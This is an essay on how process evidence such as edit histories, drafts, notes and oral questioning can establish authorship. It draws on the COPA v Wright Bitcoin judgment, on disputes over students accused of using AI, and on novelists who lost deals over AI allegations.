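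Keeping a record of one's writing may not stay voluntary. Suppose 10 students in a class of 100 cheat, and 2 of them forge a record. If only 18 of the 90 honest students keep a record, cheats make up 8 of the 80 students without one, or 10%, the same as in the whole class. If 81 honest students keep one, cheats make up 8 of the 17 students without one, or 47%. Not having a record looks more suspicious as more students keep them, so an institution needs a rule that a missing record doesn't count against anyone.

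Summaries reveal less than full logs. Mills asks for the total time, which text the student typed or pasted, and how the student used Grammarly, but not for the times of day when the student worked. The details a summary should omit depend on the risk. Removing the words protects the writer's opinions and sources, but software might still infer illness from the timing. Removing only the timing protects against that inference but leaves the opinions and sources exposed. A summary may also omit details that would clear an honest writer, so writers should be able to keep the full record for themselves.

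Giving writers more control over a full log seems to help less than one might expect. When Caleb Syndergaard and John Edwards let programming students delete parts of their keystroke history, few did, and students' reported comfort hardly changed. They also let students check their own logs for signs of plagiarism, but the check flagged nearly every file because the instructor had supplied starter code that students were meant to paste in.

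A log can also stay encrypted until there is a reason to open it. In 2024, Björn Fischer and colleagues proposed a system for programming courses in which an instructor can't browse students' work without a trustee. This protects students from casual inspection, but they have to trust the trustee.

The GDPR requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, but it doesn't set a fixed period. For coursework, a university could delete its copy once the deadline for appealing the grade has passed, unless a dispute is under way. A retention period is harder to set for research, because an accusation may come years after publication. Letting the author keep a timestamped record would help her defend herself without requiring the journal to store her drafts indefinitely.

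An alternative for students who don't want to share a record, such as the conference that Mills offers, is equal only if it earns the same credit, takes about the same effort and doesn't require students to give a reason. Having every student choose between the options at the start of term would also help, because nobody would have to ask for an exception.

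## How process evidence has fared in disputes

Few judges have had to decide what a record of the writing process proves. The most thorough test so far was a civil trial in London over who wrote the Bitcoin white paper. The paper introduced the cryptocurrency in 2008 and was published under the pseudonym Satoshi Nakamoto. Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist, says he is Satoshi, and sued the developers who maintain Bitcoin's software. The Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA), a group of cryptocurrency and technology companies, asked the High Court to declare that he isn't.

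The judge, James Mellor, heard the case in February and March 2024. On the last day he announced that the evidence was overwhelming and that Wright had neither written the white paper nor created Bitcoin. His *Approved Judgment* (2024) gave his reasons two months later, which deal with a digital signature that Wright never published and an edit history that he apparently didn't know existed.

### A signature that would have taken minutes

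Satoshi created the first bitcoins in January 2009, and the public keys for some of them are in Bitcoin's public ledger. If Wright held a matching private key, he could have signed a message with it and published the signature for anyone to check. The message would have had to be new, such as a sentence about that day's news, because anyone can copy Satoshi's 2009 signatures from the ledger.

Wright's own expert on cryptocurrency, ZeMing Gao, had publicly staked his reputation on Wright being Satoshi. But he accepted under cross-examination that such a test takes a few minutes, according to *Mr ZeMing Gao*, the part of the judgment about him. A sceptic chooses the message, Wright signs it and hands over the signature, and the sceptic checks it on a separate computer, without any risk to the private key.

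Instead, Wright had held private sessions in 2016 for a few journalists and two prominent figures in Bitcoin, Jon Matonis and Gavin Andresen, who signed non-disclosure agreements. *Conclusions on the private signing sessions* explains why the experts on both sides considered the sessions unreliable. With Matonis and the journalists, Wright used his own laptop both to sign messages and to check the signatures, so a doctored program could have displayed a success message whatever he typed. Andresen insisted on a different computer for the check, but *Conclusions on the private signing sessions* notes that his session still left out steps needed to make it reliable. Wright also added his initials to the message Andresen had chosen, and Mellor saw no good reason for this.

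A valid signature would have shown that Wright controlled a key from Bitcoin's first days. That would have been strong evidence for his claim, but it would not have proved that he wrote the paper. Satoshi could have shared the key or had it stolen. Mellor also thought it likely that several people had contributed to Bitcoin, so one of them might have held a key without writing any of the paper.

A missing signature is weaker evidence than a valid one, because people lose keys. But Mellor did not believe that Satoshi would have lost the key to every early block of bitcoins. Satoshi could also have revealed something about the early work that only its creator knew. Wright revealed nothing like that, and he made mistakes about dealings with Satoshi that the other people involved had not previously made public.

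### The files on Overleaf

Wright also relied on documents that he said dated from when he was writing the paper. *The ‘tease’*, another part of the judgment, recounts that his solicitors announced a new set on 27 November 2023, ten weeks before the trial. These were LaTeX files, stored on Overleaf, that Wright claimed would exactly reproduce the white paper. His solicitors asked for tight restrictions on disclosing them and for a later trial.

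| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2023, from noon to 2:30 p.m. | Wright demonstrates files on Overleaf to his solicitors |
| 17 November, 4:26 p.m. | He creates a new folder, copies the files into it and, by his solicitors' account, deletes the old folders |
| 17 November, 5:29 p.m., to 24 November, 5:07 p.m. | He edits the files, and Overleaf records the changes |
| 1 December | He swears that nobody could feasibly reconstruct such files from the published paper |
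| 13 and 29 December | His solicitors, on his instructions, describe his edits as minor corrections |
| 16 February 2024 | The full edit data reach the other side, midway through the trial |

The log almost went unnoticed. The court had ordered Wright to hand over the data, and in January he supplied material from a folder called "Bitcoin". That material happened to include a file from another folder, "Maths (OLD)", where he had done much of the work. The developers' barrister told him that they would never have known about all his changes without this slip.

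The developers turned the log into two animations. According to the judgment, the first frame shows a reasonable approximation of the white paper's first page, followed by a mess. Over the next few hours Wright adjusted the first page, then worked through the others roughly in order. He stretched and shrank the spaces between words to make the lines break in the right places. The next afternoon he added a command that made the headings jump to unnatural sizes. He replaced the pictures and nudged them into position, and the first took about 55 rows of the log.

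Mellor called the animations "the digital equivalent of a video" of the forgery. Wright had reconstructed the files from the published paper, something he had sworn was practically infeasible.

When the data came out, Wright changed his account. His solicitors wrote that he had experimented with the files over the years and was now undoing those changes. In the witness box, he said he had been demonstrating the software to them. The developers had coloured the animation's background red for the period of the demonstrations, which covered four frames.

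Wright's barristers urged caution because a finding of forgery would badly damage his reputation. Mellor replied, in *The forgery allegations concerned with Dr Wright's original disclosure*, that someone who forges documents must accept the consequences. An English civil court can find forgery if it is more likely than not, though judges expect stronger evidence for a grave accusation than for a trivial one. The Court of Appeal refused Wright permission to appeal in November 2024.

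### Why the log was convincing

Overleaf created the log and held it on its own servers, and Wright apparently didn't know about it. If he had known, he could have prepared the files on his own computer and uploaded them when they were finished. The log would then have contained one large block of text, with no trace of how he made it. An edit history is weaker evidence when students know their instructor will read it.

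A summary of the log could also have misled the court. Wright made many small changes over a week, repeatedly adjusting what he had already done. Software that looks for insertions, deletions and returns to earlier passages might well have classified this as composing. The developers made the difference obvious in one of the animations by laying the edits over the white paper, which showed that he was working towards a text that already existed. An instructor who suspects a student of copying from a chatbot usually has no such text to compare with the student's edits.

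The log couldn't show what was in the files before 17 November, because Wright had deleted the earlier folders. Mellor saw no good reason for the deletion. Other evidence came from the files themselves, which relied on LaTeX packages and commands that weren't available when Satoshi wrote the paper. Experts on both sides agreed that Satoshi hadn't used LaTeX.

Most of Wright's other documents came from sources he controlled. Mellor concluded that Wright had forged documents "on a grand scale", and that most of the forgeries were clumsy. Mellor also considered evidence unrelated to files, such as how differently Wright and Satoshi dealt with other people. He said he weighed each piece of evidence separately and then in light of the rest. COPA's solicitors, Bird & Bird, quote his conclusion that Wright had used the courts "as a vehicle for fraud" in *Written judgment delivered in COPA v Wright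 trial*.

### Students accused of using AI

When a student is accused of using AI, universities usually ask whether misconduct is more likely than not, although some in the United States require clear and convincing evidence. These cases rarely involve weeks of hearings and a team of experts. In England and Wales, students can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, an ombudsman for higher education, whose guidance puts the burden of proof on the university.

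Courts usually ask whether the institution followed a fair procedure and had a rational basis for its decision, and they seldom decide who wrote an essay. A student can therefore lose even if the judge might have weighed the edit history differently.

In November 2024 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to order Hingham High School to raise a student's grade for a history project. The revision history showed that he had spent about 52 minutes in the document, compared with seven to nine hours for most of his classmates. The 52 minutes alone would have been weak evidence of AI use, because he could have written the text elsewhere. But the text also cited books that don't exist, which is hard to explain innocently. His parents argued mainly that the school had not clearly banned AI. At that stage the judge only had to decide whether they were likely to win.

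The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that an edit history had helped clear Leigh Burrell, a student at the University of Houston-Downtown. She had received a zero for a mock cover letter after Turnitin's detector flagged it. Google Docs showed that she had drafted and revised the letter over two days. She sent the head of the English department 15 pages of time-stamped screenshots and notes, and the department restored her grade. An autotyper could have produced a similar history, but nothing in the article suggests that she used one. For a short assignment, the screenshots could reasonably be enough to resolve the doubt in her favor.

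Adelphi University in New York penalised Orion Newby after Turnitin's detector flagged his essay as AI-generated, although other detectors classified it as human-written. Early in 2026 a state judge overturned the decision because it lacked a valid basis. Newby did not rely mainly on an edit history, and the ruling was about the weakness of the university's case, so it shows little about what a student's drafts can prove.

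Sometimes a trace of the process survives by accident. The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, a doctoral student, after professors concluded that he had used AI in a remote exam in 2024. They compared his answers with ChatGPT's and pointed to an earlier homework assignment in which he had left an instruction to make the text more casual, like the work of a foreign student. Yang denies using AI in the exam and sued in 2025. He says he used it on the homework only to check his English. The instruction is good evidence that he used a model on the homework, but much weaker evidence that he used one in the exam.

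Even when a university's rules require it to prove misconduct, students may in practice have to prove their innocence. Australia's ABC reported in October 2025 that the Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 suspected cases of misconduct in the previous year, about 90% of them involving AI. The university said these totals were substantially overstated. It dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and had stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025. Students described having to hand over notes and internet search histories to clear themselves. A student who had kept no notes and had deleted her browser history would have struggled to do so, even though neither fact suggests cheating.

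### Novels that nobody could authenticate

Publishers have no agreed procedure. In July 2026 Jerry Falade, a doctoral student at Southern Methodist University in Dallas, won a deal for his first crime novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*. Minotaur Books had outbid 13 other publishers and reportedly offered more than $2 million. Within days, his agents withdrew the book.

Falade denies using AI to write the book. According to KERA's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026), his agent, Marc Gerald, told the trade magazine *The Bookseller* that Falade had given conflicting answers about AI after an editor raised concerns. Falade feared that someone had run the book through faulty detection software, but Gerald denied this.

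The agents said in an email that they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved from origin to completion" (quoted in Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations*, 2026). They didn't say that a model had written the novel. Falade told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had used AI for research but not for the writing. He has hired a lawyer and still wants to publish the book. In a later *Journal* report, which To Vima carried, he called the accusations racially motivated.

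The agents say they asked Falade about AI during the submission process and trusted his answer, but Falade says "no one asked me anything" (quoted in Illingworth, 2026, *You Will Be Accused of Using AI*). A written record of any questions and answers would have settled at least that disagreement.

Falade says he has time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages about the book, according to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026). The messages could be the most useful, because the people who received them have their own copies. Nobody has published an independent examination of this material, so the public can't tell whether it would clear him. Plagiarism Today argues that the agents must have had serious doubts, since they gave up a commission of at least $300,000. Giving up the commission is some evidence of what they believed, but they also had a reputation with publishers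 to protect.

Drafts also failed to settle doubts about another novel that autumn, *Wild Horse Country* by Kathryn O'Connor Mertens. The author had shared eleven drafts and a notebook of character and plot plans, but an agent, Sara O'Keefe, told colleagues in a letter that a significant question mark remained. O'Keefe had heard the concerns at nine o'clock that morning, which left little time to examine the drafts. Kathleen Schmidt, who reproduced the letter online, notes that the detector Pangram had flagged the book but two others had not. The Bookseller reports in *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* that O'Connor Mertens denies using AI and says her drafts, handwritten notes and research show she wrote the novel.

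An author who promises proof can also struggle to produce it. In September 2026 the organisers of the Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary prize, removed a novel by the Canadian-Haitian writer Thélyson Orélien from their longlist. He denied using AI and said that he and his publishers were preparing a file to prove it, according to The Citizen's *French literary prize removes novel from longlist after AI claims* (2026). A month later his publisher confirmed that he had given up, according to *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026) by Entangled Text, a company that sells writing software. He also faced claims of plagiarism. Dropping the effort doesn't show that he used AI, because an author who never expected to need a record may have little to put in such a file.

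### Questioning the author

Talking to the author can fill gaps in the record. An examiner might ask the plant biologist why she excluded three seedlings, which objection worried her most, or what she would have written had the result gone the other way. Someone who did the work can usually give more detail than the paper does. But someone who carefully studied a chatbot's essay can also explain it, and so can an author who did all the thinking and had a model write the sentences.

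Some evidence suggests that people remember less of a text when a model helped write it. In 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT had 54 people write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. When interviewed afterwards, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. The gap narrowed in later sessions, when participants could expect the question.

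Even the large first gap would be a poor basis for punishment. At those rates, if 10 students in a class of 100 used ChatGPT, about 8 of them would fail the quoting test. About 10 of the 90 who didn't use it would also fail, so more than half of those who failed would be honest.

People can also struggle to explain their own work. In a 2021 paper, Teemu Lehtinen, Aleksi Lukkarinen and Lassi Haaranen report that a third of the students they questioned in an introductory programming course had trouble explaining code they had just submitted. The researchers mainly saw this as a sign of fragile learning, since a beginner can get a program to work by trial and error without understanding why it works, though some students may have copied their code.

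Examiners should not rely on whether a student looks nervous. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of about 200 studies in which people judged whether someone was lying, usually without any other evidence. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Questioning works better when the interviewer can check the answers against evidence. In another study from 2006, Maria Hartwig and colleagues had Swedish police trainees question students, some of whom had stolen a wallet as part of the experiment. Trainees who had learned to hear the suspect's full account before revealing the evidence judged 85% of cases correctly, compared with 56% for the others. Innocent suspects tended to mention facts that matched the evidence, while guilty ones avoided or denied them.

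An instructor could use an edit history in the same way. Suppose the history shows a single large paste on Tuesday night, and the instructor asks how the student wrote the essay before revealing what the history contains. A student who dictated the essay can say so, and her recording can confirm it. A student who says he typed it in the document over three evenings has contradicted the record. Wright was in a similar position, because his solicitors had twice described his edits as minor corrections before the full log came out.

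This method suits an informal first conversation better than a hearing. An accused student needs to see the evidence in time to answer it, and she may honestly misremember when she wrote something. The 85% figure comes from police trainees questioning people about a wallet, and it may not apply to a lecturer asking about an essay.

Oral questioning used to be too expensive for large classes, but AI has made it much cheaper. Panos Ipeirotis and Konstantinos Rizakos at New York University had a voice agent examine 36 students on their coursework for about 25 minutes each, at a total cost of about $15. Of the students who answered their survey, 70% agreed that the exam tested their understanding, but 83% found it more stressful than a written exam. The stress may be much worse for some students, including those who stammer or are speaking a second language. Written questions, extra time or permission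 to consult notes can help, although notes also help students who need to look up what their own essays argue.

### Supervised writing, notes and sources

An essay written under supervision gives an examiner a sample that the student certainly produced herself. The fairest comparison with the disputed work is on things that don't change quickly, such as whether the student can use the central concepts of the course. Style is a less reliable basis for comparison because in an exam the student has an hour, no sources and no chance to revise. Babalola and colleagues also found that even the same person's typing and revising vary greatly from one assignment to another.

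German judges have accepted a comparison of this kind, though with earlier writing that wasn't supervised. In November 2023 the administrative court in Munich refused to order the Technical University to admit an applicant to a master's programme. A detector had flagged the applicant's essay, and experienced examiners found it strikingly more polished than one the applicant had submitted a year earlier. The court treated this as enough for a provisional finding that AI had written much of the essay. However, people do improve in a year, and an honest applicant might have paid for language lessons or a proofreader.

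Notes and sources are easier to check than style. An instructor can look up each reference, see whether it supports the sentence that cites it and ask the student where she found it. The Hingham project failed this check because some of the books it cited didn't exist. Library loan records, emails to a supervisor and comments from classmates are also useful, since other people hold copies. Handwritten notes are weaker evidence, because a student can copy them from a chatbot's outline. But notes that include a false start are hard to fake if the student can explain it and her supervisor remembers discussing it.

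### Who should have to prove what

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. When the university bears it, a panel that can't decide whether a student wrote an essay honestly has to dismiss the case. If the student bears it, the panel has to find against them.

Lawyers distinguish this from a lighter duty to answer specific evidence. In the Munich case, the court thought the university's evidence was strong enough that the applicant had to offer a realistic alternative explanation, and it found none convincing. Universities in general could take the same approach. They could reasonably ask a student to explain a reference to a book that doesn't exist, but a detector score alone shouldn't trigger the same duty because it gives her nothing specific to explain.

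A person who claims rights as an author is in a different position from one defending herself against an accusation. Wright wanted to control how others used Bitcoin, so it was reasonable to expect him to support his claim. In a dispute over credit, such as the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, each side makes a claim and may hold records that the other needs. A student accused of cheating has usually claimed only what every student claims by submitting an essay.

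Some authors now offer proof before anyone asks. In November 2026 the novelist Lincoln Michel (2026) wrote that an editor was, for the first time, receiving submissions with notes promising time-stamped drafts. He was sharing a post by another writer, who suggested that authors send a detector's results with their query letters. As such offers become normal, editors may begin to wonder about manuscripts that arrive without one.

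Treating a missing record as evidence of cheating is dangerous when the standard of proof is the usual one, more likely than not. In the earlier example of a class of 100, 8 of the 10 cheats had no record of their writing. If 86 of the 90 honest students have one, those 8 cheats make up two-thirds of the 12 students without a record. A panel applying that standard could then convict all 12, including 4 honest students, without any other evidence.

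A university can avoid this by refusing to convict on a missing record alone, and it can also ask why the record is missing. American federal courts already consider the reason when a party loses electronic evidence it should have preserved. They may presume that the lost files were unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive the other side of them, and carelessness isn't enough. The current American rule on research misconduct likewise treats destroying records as evidence of misconduct when a researcher does it after learning of an accusation. By the same reasoning, a panel has grounds to suspect a student who deletes her edit history the day after her instructor asks for it, but not one whose history is missing because she made a clean copy months earlier.

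If a course requires students to record their writing, the instructor can respond to a missing record with a modest penalty for breaking the rule, or with a short oral examination instead. Either would be fairer than treating the missing record as proof of cheating. Students would need to know the rule before they start, because they cannot record the writing of an essay after it is finished.

Publishing contracts could also settle more in advance. American copyright doesn't protect text that a machine wrote without enough human expression, and prompts alone don't qualify as such expression, so a publisher that pays $2 million for a book has reason to care how it was written. But To Vima's *Wall Street Journal* report quotes an agent, Amanda Annis, who says that standards "don't exist right now", and an executive at one of the five largest publishers who decided against adding specific terms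 on AI. Some agents refuse anyone who uses AI even for research, while others don't ask. The Authors Guild gives its "human authored" label to writers who sign a statement, which nobody checks.

A better contract would say which uses of AI it allows, which records the author should keep and who will examine them if someone raises a doubt. It would also give the author time to respond before the agent writes to the whole industry. Falade's agents didn't have to prove anything to withdraw his novel, and a private business can't be expected to hold a trial. But if an author has agreed to keep records, someone should at least read them.
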